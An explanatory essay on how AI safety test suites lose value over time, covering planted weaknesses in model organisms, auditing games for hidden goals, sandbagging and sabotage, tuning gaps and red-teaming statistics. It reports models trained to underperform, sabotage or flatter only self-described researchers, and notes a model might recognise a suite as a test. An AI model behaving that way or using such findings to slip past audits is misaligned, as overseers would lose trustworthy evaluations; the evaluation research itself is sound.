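Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs. This assumption is hard to apply to language models, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and a badly trained model may not be close to a well-behaved one in any useful sense. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether suites that find planted weaknesses in models also find natural ones.

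### Meta's privacy faults

Traditional tools plant faults all over a program. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that plants only faults related to a chosen concern, in this case privacy. A language model receives an example of an earlier privacy bug and rewrites some code to contain a similar one. If the existing tests still pass, they have a gap, and the model writes a new test that passes on the correct code and fails on the faulty version.

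In late 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in products including WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as truly different from the original code and wrote 571 new tests. 277 of these tests covered no new lines, so a team choosing tests by coverage would have discarded them. In trials at WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

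When ACH's check called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79 percent of the time, but it found only 47 percent of the equivalent mutants. Many of these added only a comment describing a bug that the model had not written. After the team discarded identical copies and removed the added comments, the figures rose to 95 and 96 percent.

Kill rates can also help decide who should write a suite. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services written by AI agents. Tests from an agent that had not seen the builder's work found more of the faults than the builder's own tests. Using a model from a different company for the independent tests did not improve the results further.

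### Changing the prompts or changing the system

Mutation testing, in its original sense, measures a test suite by running it unchanged on altered versions of a system. AI researchers mostly use "mutation" for changes to prompts, such as rewording a request to see whether the same model still refuses it, which measures the model rather than the suite.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) draws this distinction and applies the original method to teams of AI agents. Each team has rules about which tools each agent may use and which agents may hand work to others. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 faulty versions of ten such teams, for example by removing a handoff, breaking a tool or lifting a ban. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, the researchers ran each test three times and counted a fault as detected only if at least two runs differed from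 the original's usual behaviour.

The study compared three ordinary ways of choosing tests: a developer's quick check, a random sample and a set that checks whether each agent can do its job. The quick check did best, detecting 71.7 percent of the faults that changed how the agents worked together. Of the 177 faults that could lead an agent to make a forbidden tool call, it detected only 55.9 percent. A suite with a test for every rule detected all of them, but this was guaranteed because a fault counted as detectable only if that suite detected it. The other three suites are simplified versions of what developers do, so real suites may do better or worse.

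The score on forbidden calls is low because ordinary tests don't check whether a ban still holds. Suppose one of the library's agents recommends novels and another can look up borrowing records. If someone lifts the ban on the first agent reading those records, readers still get good recommendations and every ordinary test still passes. A tester can find the fault reliably only by trying to make the first agent open the records.

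Testers can also plant faults in the judge. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) examines a program that checks files of evidence for forgery. The program's 114 tests ran it extensively but missed 75 faults planted at the points where it should reject a file. The developer had already built a tool for planting faults in other systems, but admits to never having tested this program the same way.

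### Models with planted weaknesses

All these faults are in code or in the rules around a model. A researcher can plant one in the model itself by fine-tuning a copy until it misbehaves in a known way. Researchers call such a copy a model organism. It serves as a positive control, like a blood sample that a laboratory knows to be infected. If the test comes back negative, something is wrong with the test. AI developers could use model organisms to measure how often a test flags a model with a known weakness, a figure that Kaur notes they almost never report.

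So far, researchers have used these models mainly in auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. In an early game at Anthropic, human teams looked for a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents did in the same game and how a separate red-teaming agent did on ten other planted behaviours.

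In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations planted in some models a tendency to underperform on tests of ability. The auditors received five models, some of them harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three copies of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones.

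The largest collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), with 56 models. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, each planted in four ways. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Game | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
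| Anthropic, hidden goal | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| Anthropic, hidden goal | One AI agent | Found in 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, hidden goal | Many agents pooling their findings | Found in 42% of attempts |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | Red-teaming agent, with human review | 7 of 10 found |
| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, not allowed to train the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
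| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, allowed to train them | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent and a human | 3 of 3 found, with no false alarms |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent, chat only | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best extra tool | Found in 58.0% of attempts |

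The results are not comparable across games because the weaknesses, time limits and definitions of success differ. Several of the samples are also tiny.

A test of a suite also needs negative controls, because a gate that blocked every model would have a perfect kill rate. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' study, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models but wrongly accused all three harmless decoys. In coding benchmarks, *SWE-ABS* (2026) checks for both kinds of error by altering known solutions, looking for wrong versions that pass the tests and correct versions that fail them.

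Taylor's and Sheshadri's teams both made sure that their planted behaviours were real, much as mutation testers remove equivalent mutants. Each of Taylor's underperforming models had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt included a secret password. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios on each model and confirmed that it showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did.

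Narrow weaknesses are probably harder for a fixed suite to find than for an auditor, who can follow up a strange answer. One behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. An agent using ordinary chat rarely discovered it, and a fixed suite would find it only if someone had thought to include a prompt from such a person.

Averages can hide a weakness even when a suite contains the right prompts. In the sabotage experiment, the AI agent's notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but for two of the three saboteurs the overall scores did not reveal it. The library's suite could fail in the same way, because only two of its 200 prompts are requests in Spanish about plot twists. A copy that revealed every plot twist in Spanish, but otherwise behaved perfectly, would fail 1 percent of the prompts and pass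 the 2 percent gate.

Another of Anthropic's agents produced the closest result to a kill rate for a stored suite. The agent was told which behaviour to look for and wrote an automated test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. A release suite has a harder task, because nobody knows in advance which weakness a new model will have.

### Forty weaknesses in the library's chatbot

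Suppose the library makes 40 copies of its chatbot and plants a different weakness in each. For example, one copy reveals murderers to anyone who claims to be a teacher. The library writes 50 new prompts for each weakness and gives them to both that copy and the original. Four copies behave no differently from the original, so the library drops them and keeps the other 36.

It then runs the old 200-prompt suite on each copy three times. A weakness counts as detected if the gate blocks the copy in at least two runs. The unaltered chatbot passes, and the gate blocks 30 of the 36 copies, a kill rate of 83 percent.

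A year later the library has a new model, which the developer has repaired several times using the same suite. The library plants weaknesses from the same 36 families by the same method and uses prompts from outside the suite to confirm that all 36 are present. The gate now blocks only 20 copies, or 56 percent.

| Planted weakness responds to | Copies | Blocked in the first model | Blocked in the later model |
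|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests in one message | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| False pretexts in one message | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Attempts spread over several messages | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 30 (83%) | 20 (56%) |

The low numbers for longer conversations reflect a gap the suite has had from the start. The results for direct requests are more worrying, because the suite used to detect all 16 of those weaknesses and now misses five, even though its prompts have not changed.

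The lower kill rate makes a pass weaker evidence for releasing a new version. Suppose the library thinks a new version is equally likely to have one of these weaknesses or none, and suppose a version with none always passes. The probability that a version has a weakness despite passing was 14 percent at the old kill rate and is 31 percent at the new one.

Suppose the suite now misses 12 planted weaknesses that it once detected, and detects two that it once missed. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 14 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3 percent of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher if related weaknesses tend to change together.

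The fall could still have several causes. After so much training on the old prompts, a copy might refuse those exact wordings but still reveal the culprit when asked in other words. The later model might recognise the suite as a test. Or the planting method might produce narrower weaknesses in the new model. The library can investigate by running matched fresh prompts on the same 36 copies. If these catch about 30, the old prompts have become less effective, and training on them is the likely cause. If they catch only about 20, recognition or the planting method is a better explanation.

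Attack drift cannot explain the fall, because the library's planted weaknesses came from the same families both times. Likewise, a steady kill rate does not show that a suite is up to date, because the rate covers only the kinds of attack for which somebody has planted a weakness.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. They have planted weaknesses in models, checked that the weaknesses took hold, and measured how often auditors find them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh have scored fixed suites on faults in the rules around a model. Scoring a general adversarial suite by the share of fine-tuned copies it blocks is still a proposal, as is repeating the measurement on a later model to track decay.

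Some proposals would also make such checks part of a release decision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers test their oversight on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Sion and April propose that a contract for AI-written software could require its tests to kill every mutant of certain critical code. For self-driving cars, *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes improving a test suite until it kills every non-equivalent mutant before using it to judge the real system.

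### Unnatural faults, better hiding and cost

Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces inside a model, which may help an auditor who can inspect its internals. Models may also be unusually likely to state their planted weaknesses. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models trained to have gender or race bias in medical reasoning, and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often an auditor succeeded by questioning it.

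Planted weaknesses can also be harder to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that this seemed true of faults planted in programs by hand, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be harder to catch than models that underperform by accident, because they trained the models directly to underperform and the models never had to reason about it in writing.

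If planted weaknesses are easier to catch than natural faults, the library's 83 percent overestimates the rate for natural faults. A low kill rate would then be especially worrying, because a suite that misses easy faults will probably miss harder ones. The comparison over time is less affected if the planted weaknesses are equally easy to catch in both models.

That condition may not hold, which is the most serious problem with the example. In AuditBench, how easy a behaviour was to find depended heavily on how it was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. That 29-point difference is slightly larger than the library's whole fall, and the underlying model was the same in both groups. Using the same training recipe twice may not be enough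 either, because a more capable model could learn to hide the same behaviour better.

The library's maintainers can reduce this problem by using prompts from outside the suite to measure how often each weakness appears in both models, then comparing only copies in which it appears about equally often. They can also plant each weakness by more than one method. If ordinary readers can see the later model's weaknesses but the suite misses them, the suite has become less useful for release decisions, even if nobody tuned the model to pass it.

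A developer can also overfit to the planted weaknesses. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes researchers planting defects to test the automatic gates in their own proof-checking system. In four classes of attack, 14 of 17 defects got through at first, and none did after repairs. Only new defects could show whether the repairs work beyond those 17, so some families of weakness in the library should be kept secret from whoever updates the suite.

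Planting the weaknesses costs more than running the suite. For one planting method, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model on 6,000 conversations, and for the other they generated 40,000 documents per behaviour. They kept training cheap by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. Copies of a leading model would cost more to train and run, and those with dangerous weaknesses would need secure storage. Running a 200-prompt suite three times on each of 36 copies produces 21,600 replies, which a program can collect and a judge model can score. By comparison, Taylor and colleagues allowed their auditors 240 hours of work for five models.

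Developers who cannot train many copies can start with faults that need no training. The library could delete the instruction to keep endings secret, switch off its filter for Spanish or let the chatbot open borrowing records, and see whether the gate blocks the result. These faults test whether the suite catches mistakes in the product around the model, but not whether it can find a weakness that the model learned in training.

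## Measuring how much a suite has decayed

A developer who cannot afford to plant weaknesses can measure decay through the tuning gap:

tuning gap = failure rate on matched fresh items − failure rate on old items

Suppose the library's suite has grown to 500 prompts, and the people who wrote them write another 500 by the same procedure. The latest chatbot fails 1 old prompt (0.2 percent) and 15 new ones (3.0 percent), a gap of 2.8 percentage points. It would pass the library's 2 percent gate on the old prompts but fail it on the new ones.

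Some of that gap could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

which comes to about 0.8 points here. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1.3 to 4.3 points. The formula is rough when one of the counts is as low as 1, but a method better suited to small counts gives a similar interval, 1.3 to 4.7. Near-duplicates among the prompts would widen it.

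Few safety benchmarks include even this much statistical analysis. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they examined rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail proportions, and that benchmarks typically report these without confidence intervals.

### Removing differences in difficulty

The fresh prompts might be harder, as the photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet probably were. The library can check this with a reference model that its developer froze before the suite existed. Nobody could have tuned that model to the suite, so any gap between its scores on the suite and on the fresh prompts must have another cause.

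| | Old prompts | Fresh prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.4 points |
| Latest chatbot | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.8 points |
| Improvement since the reference | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

Suppose the fresh prompts are harder and raise any model's failure rate by d points, and tuning has lowered the latest chatbot's failure rate on the old prompts by t points. The chatbot's gap is d + t and the reference model's gap is d, so subtracting the second from the first leaves t, or 2.4 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The reference model fails more often overall, but this affects its rates on both sets of prompts and cancels out in its gap.

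The bottom row shows the decay another way. Since the reference model, the failure rate has fallen by 3.8 points on the old prompts but only 1.4 on fresh ones, so about 37 percent of the apparent improvement carried over.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the reference model's rates are uncertain too. If all four rates are independent, the 95 percent interval for the corrected gap runs from −0.5 to 5.3 points, so the library can no longer rule out that tuning had no effect. If the failure rates stayed the same, the library would need about 750 prompts in each set for the interval to exclude zero. The true uncertainty may be smaller if both models tend to fail on the same prompts.

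The method also assumes that harder prompts raise both models' failure rates by the same number of percentage points, but the increase might instead be proportional. The reference model failed 10 percent more often on the fresh prompts. A 10 percent increase on a rate of 0.2 percent is only 0.02 points, so tuning would account for nearly all of the 2.8 points. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contaminated benchmarks, deals with this by using several reference models and allowing for a curved relationship between scores on the two sets.

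A reference model that is too weak causes a related error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the same subtraction on models that answer questions about past events, some of which they may have read about. It explains that the control model can be less capable than the model under test but must respond the same way to differences between the questions. A reference chatbot that revealed the murderer to everyone would fail every prompt in both sets, no matter how much harder the fresh prompts were, and the library would wrongly attribute the difference in difficulty to tuning.

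The way the old prompts were selected also affects the measurement. If the suite includes only prompts that defeated the reference model, some of those failures were bad luck, and the model will do better on fresh prompts that were not selected this way. The reference model's gap would then be negative, and subtracting it would exaggerate the tuning. To avoid this, the fresh prompts have to be selected against the same model by the same rule.

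### Leaking a test on purpose

Researchers can check these methods by deliberately training a model on test items. In one experiment, *CleanScore* (2026) leaked 100 school arithmetic problems to a model, then tested it on the leaked wording and on a fresh wording of the same problems.

| Wording | Correct before training | Correct after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 46.0% | 61.0% | +15.0 points |
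| Fresh | 48.5% | 57.0% | +8.5 points |

Before training, the model did 2.5 points worse on the leaked wording than on other wording. After training, it did 4 points better, so training had shifted the difference by 6.5 points. A tester who ran only the final model would have underestimated the effect.

The rise on the fresh wording suggests that practice on a problem can help with rewordings of it, although some of the rise may come from general improvement. *LeakScale* (2026) found more direct evidence in an experiment with 589,824 model responses. The researchers trained two copies of each model on different halves of a benchmark, so every item was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Access to the items changed the scores, and the effect persisted when they altered the wording or structure of the tasks. Fresh prompts for the library therefore need new ideas, because rewordings of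 old prompts would probably make the tuning gap look too small.

*LeakScale* measured controlled exposure late in training, and its results may not hold for test items scattered among billions of web pages in the training data. But its design suggests a simpler alternative for a developer who plans ahead. The library could split its 500 prompts at random, let the developer use 250 for repairs and withhold the rest. The two halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, so the library could compare a model's results on them without a reference model.

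The comparison would have to include every item in each half. *CleanScore* warns against looking only at items whose results changed. On the 25 problems that the model newly solved in the leaked wording, its accuracy on the fresh wording rose by 40 points, which makes the practice seem to carry over far better than it did across all 100 problems.

### Whether the failure rates are comparable

A tuning gap compares two attack success rates, so the library has to measure both under the same conditions. The number of tries is easy to get wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack method and 31 percent for a rival. The study had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but took a single response for the rival. A model with a 1 percent chance of giving a harmful response on each try has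 about a 98 percent chance of giving at least one over 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with no attack method. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model.

The library could create a tuning gap by accident if it tried each fresh prompt more times than each old one. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.3 percent chance of failing each time it answers any prompt, old or fresh. If the library tries each old prompt once and each fresh prompt ten times, and counts a prompt as failed when any attempt fails, the failure rates will be 0.3 percent for old prompts and 3.0 percent for fresh ones.

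The judge can also distort a comparison. If α is the true failure rate, the judge's average reading is

measured rate = (share of failures it catches × α) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge labels about 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The measured failure rates are still 46 and 60 percent, because the judge's mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the systems. This would happen if the judge caught 76 percent of the first system's failures and wrongly flagged 16 percent of its safe replies, but caught 90 percent of the second system's failures and wrongly flagged 30 percent of its safe replies.

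If the judge's error rates are the same on old and fresh prompts, the measured tuning gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of failures the judge catches and the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. For a judge that catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe replies, that difference is 0.79, so a measured gap of 2.8 points means a true gap of about 3.5.

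Repairs can make this calculation inaccurate, because most of the remaining failures on the old prompts may be ones the judge misses. The library should have people regrade a sample of replies to both sets, including replies the judge passed.

The fresh prompts have to be as clearly forbidden as those in the fixed suite. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. If the library's fresh prompts included more requests that the chatbot may properly answer, it would appear to fail more often.

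Some researchers compare old and new tests by checking whether they rank models in the same order. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated new safety tests and found that their correlation with individual older tests ranged from −0.06 to 0.68. Their correlation with the average of the older tests was 0.73. A low correlation may mean that an old test has decayed, or that it always measured something else. A tuning gap can exist even when the correlation is high, because every model could fail ten times as often on the new test without changing the order.

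### Plotting decay over several releases

The library can repeat the measurement at each release with a fresh batch of prompts. It should store a copy of the reference model, because a company that hosts a model may change its filters. The table shows how five releases might turn out.

| Release | Latest chatbot, old | Latest chatbot, fresh | Reference, old | Reference, fresh | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
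| 1 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.8 points |

The last column shows how the suite decays across releases. Most of the decay happens between the first and second releases, when the developer begins training on failed prompts. Before the fifth release, the developer trains on a much more varied set of attacks, and the gap narrows because the chatbot has improved on prompts it has never seen.

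A half-life, the time a suite takes to lose half its value, would summarise such a curve poorly because it assumes that the suite loses the same proportion of its remaining value in every period. A suite loses value when someone trains on it or leaks it, so it may lose nothing for a year and then most of its value in a week. The gap can also shrink, as it did in the fifth release.

The library could not establish the shape of the true curve from these figures, even if that curve were smooth. Each of the five corrected gaps is uncertain by roughly three points in either direction, so the library cannot use them to distinguish exponential decay from a straight line or a single jump.

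The curve also leaves out attack drift, which the library's maintainers have to track separately. If they plant weaknesses, they can also check for decay by measuring the kill rate over time, which is the share of planted weaknesses the suite detects.

### A second test for schools

American school districts have long judged schools by standardised tests. In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues measured how far those scores could mislead by giving third-graders a test for which their schools had not prepared them. The pupils were in a large, poor urban district that published its schools' results (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991).

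The district used one commercial test, called Test C in the study, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, which express a score as a grade and a month of the school year. In spring, the national median for third grade is 3.7.

| Test | Mathematics | Reading |
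|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year in the district | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores dropped sharply when the district introduced the new test (Test B), then recovered, mostly between the first and second years. By 1990 the district's results looked as good as ever, but its schools had slipped by about four months on the old test (Test C). The publishers had set the scales of the two tests seven years apart. After Koretz and colleagues converted Test C to a newer scale, the median school scored six months lower on it than on Test B, and five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower.

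Reading scores on Test B rose by only one month in three years. In 1990 the median school did about equally well in reading on both tests, once the scales were matched. So the large gap appeared in the subject where scores had risen more, as we would expect if much of the rise was specific to Test B. A single half-life would also be a poor summary, because the same schools taking the same two tests produced very different curves in the two subjects.

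The researchers wrote another test that covered the same material as Test B but used other formats, such as open-ended questions. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading, after the researchers allowed for the new questions being harder. According to *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* in Issues in Science and Technology, they put the two tests on a common scale using pupils in Colorado who were equally unfamiliar with both, and who served the same purpose as the reference model.

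The researchers checked whether pupils scored lower because they didn't try as hard on a test that did not count. They used a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. This form did not count either, yet pupils' scores were within one month of their official results.

That result also shows a limit of the tuning gap. The district's scores held up on a parallel form, which is a set of matched fresh items, because the pupils had prepared for the content and style of Test B rather than memorised particular questions. That preparation helped them much less on a different mathematics test. A chatbot could likewise have no tuning gap and still be unsafe, if training had fitted it to the kind of prompt the library's authors write. The library therefore needs some fresh prompts in a different style, with scores corrected using a reference model because the new prompts will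 not be equally difficult.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes that high stakes inflate scores and calls the evidence for inflation scarce. It objects that this study named neither the district nor the tests. Outsiders therefore can't check the results against public records. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts considered the study politically risky, and one district withdrew weeks before the testing. The results come from a single grade in one district. However, changes in the pupil population are unlikely to explain the overall drop, because the share of minority pupils hardly changed on average.

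Koretz later proposed building the audit into the official test. This self-monitoring test would include audit items, which cover the same material as the regular items but avoid the features that teachers have learned to expect. If scores rose on the regular items but not on the audit items, the rise would probably be inflated. Pupils would take both kinds together, so they would have the same reason to try hard on each. Mixing the two also makes it harder for a chatbot to treat the audit as a separate test.

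### The passenger side

Car safety offers a comparison backed by physical evidence. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that crash-tests cars, introduced its small overlap test, in which only the driver's side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating, "good".

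In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good for the driver.

| Passenger-side result | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure as much as 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and a door opened. The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their structures were also pushed much further into the cabin on the passenger's side, so inspecting the cars could not replace the test.

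IIHS also ran an older test, in which 40 percent of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well, so it is unlikely that the passenger's side of the RAV4 was weaker in every kind of crash. Manufacturers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where the older test covers the other side of the car. No one else ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides against it.

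These results are strong evidence that a good driver-side rating did not guarantee similar protection for the passenger. They do not show that the driver's rating was false or that manufacturers cheated. Drivers were better protected, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that let them upgrade more cars quickly. The results also do not show that the redesigns made passengers less safe, because IIHS had not tested the passenger's side of the older designs. The study covered seven models, and IIHS says normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may also strengthen the driver's side of any car.

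IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests earned a good rating. The rounds may have covered different models, but the improvement suggests that manufacturers could protect passengers once a rating depended on it. The new rating also made the passenger's side another fixed test that manufacturers could design for.

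### Estimating what nobody has found

Fresh prompts measure how often a chatbot fails in known ways. The library may also want to know how many kinds of failure its testers have missed. Suppose it pays people to make 1,000 attempts and sorts the failures into types, such as naming the murderer outright or giving away the murderer's identity through a hint. Some types turn up dozens of times, and 12 turn up only once.

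A method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses those 12 to estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of attempts = 12/1,000 = 1.2 percent

To see why, suppose we remove one attempt from the record. The other 999 lack its type only if that type appeared once. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 attempts, so the next attempt should have about a 12 in 1,000 chance of finding a type that isn't in the library.

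*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these statistics to software testing. Ecologists use them to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest, and Böhme treated each path through a program's code as a species. He tested an image-processing library with a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in 1,000,000 chance of taking a new path. After a day, the chance was below 1 in 1,000,000. No input had caused a crash. A new kind of crash would have to take a new path, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance of finding one.

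Counting paths lets Böhme make an estimate even when no failures occur. If the library's testers found no failures, the formula would give zero, which is far too optimistic. They would have to use the rule of three instead, or also sort harmless replies into types.

A related formula estimates how many types remain undiscovered by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. If 8 types in the library had appeared twice, alongside the 12 that appeared once, the estimate would be at least 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 more. After a week of testing, Böhme's fuzzer had found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408.

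A small sample gives only a loose guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a proven bound on the error of the Good-Turing estimate. For 1,000 attempts at 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take roughly 257,000 attempts. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but the library should not rely much on the decimal in 1.2 percent.

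The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide failures into types. If they counted every different hint as a separate type, more types would appear only once and the estimate would rise, even though the chatbot had not changed.

The estimate can also come out too high when a single run makes many discoveries at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which one run reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. After 100 runs, the formula gives a probability of 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one item seen in no other run. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 3 percent. The same correction would help a red team when one long conversation exposes several new failures.

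Adaptive attackers cause a more dangerous error, because they can make the estimate too low. Good-Turing estimation relies on every attempt being an independent draw from the same distribution. An attacker who finds a weakness tends to return to it, which produces many repeats and few types seen only once. What the attacker learns may also make a different weakness easier to reach. The estimate can therefore fall while the actual chance of finding something new rises.

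Böhme's fuzzer was adaptive too, since it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code, and in 2018 the estimates still seemed fairly accurate. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard formulas substantially underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers of this kind. A tester who trusted them might stop orders of magnitude too early to reach the intended level of safety. The paper proposes estimators that allow for adaptation, but these are for software, and a human attacker changes strategy in less regular ways than a fuzzer.

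Red teams do not yet seem to publish Good-Turing estimates for language models. The closest use is in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which estimates how often a machine-learning system will encounter situations that were rare or absent in its data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then uses the most dangerous queries to forecast failures among the far larger number of queries that users will send. The forecast relies on future queries resembling past ones, so attack drift would make it less reliable.

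Any such estimate is also specific to the people who made the attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-teaming results can change significantly with the team's makeup, its instructions and the number of rounds. The library can test its 1.2 percent estimate by hiring a second team to make another 1,000 attempts. If the estimate holds for the second team, about 12 of those attempts should reveal a type of failure that the first team never saw. If 60 do, the second team is trying things that the first did not, and the original estimate was too low for attackers like them.

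## Refreshing a suite without losing comparability

When a suite's old prompts have lost much of their value, its maintainers will want new ones, but new prompts make chatbots harder to compare. If last year's chatbot failed 3 percent of the old prompts and this year's fails 3 percent of the new ones, the chatbot may not have changed, or it may have improved while the prompts got harder. Reusing the old prompts rules out a difference in difficulty, but this year's chatbot may have learned them.

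The library can renew its suite or protect it in several ways, and most large programmes combine them.

| Method | Protects against | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden set at an outside body | Training on the prompts, by accident or on purpose | An independent staff and access agreements | Testing exposes the prompts; outsiders can't spot faulty ones |
| Scheduled rotation | Slow leaks and repeated tuning to one set | A steady supply of prompts | New prompts may be easier or harder |
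| A pipeline that anyone can rerun | A shortage of new prompts | Computing power and checking | New prompts share the blind spots of the models that helped select them |
| Public contests and bounties | Attacks the staff had not thought of | Prizes and people to check entries | Entrants repeat whatever wins, and it soon stops working |
| Additions from incidents | Failures that have already happened in use | Investigation | The harm comes first |

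Contests are good at finding unexpected attacks, as Nasr and colleagues showed with theirs. But winning attacks become less effective over time, and those from the Gray Swan Arena now rarely work on leading models. Incidents can expose a problem that nobody had thought to test for, such as sycophancy in GPT-4o. The developer will train on an incident straight away, though, so it is soon useful only as a regression test.

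Rotating the test questions limits how long a leak can do damage. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that keeps each test set confidential until the evaluation period, publishes it afterwards and uses a new set next time. Outsiders can then check the retired questions. A schedule alone doesn't guarantee that much of a test will change. China's rule, for example, requires monthly updates but doesn't specify how many questions must change.

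### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

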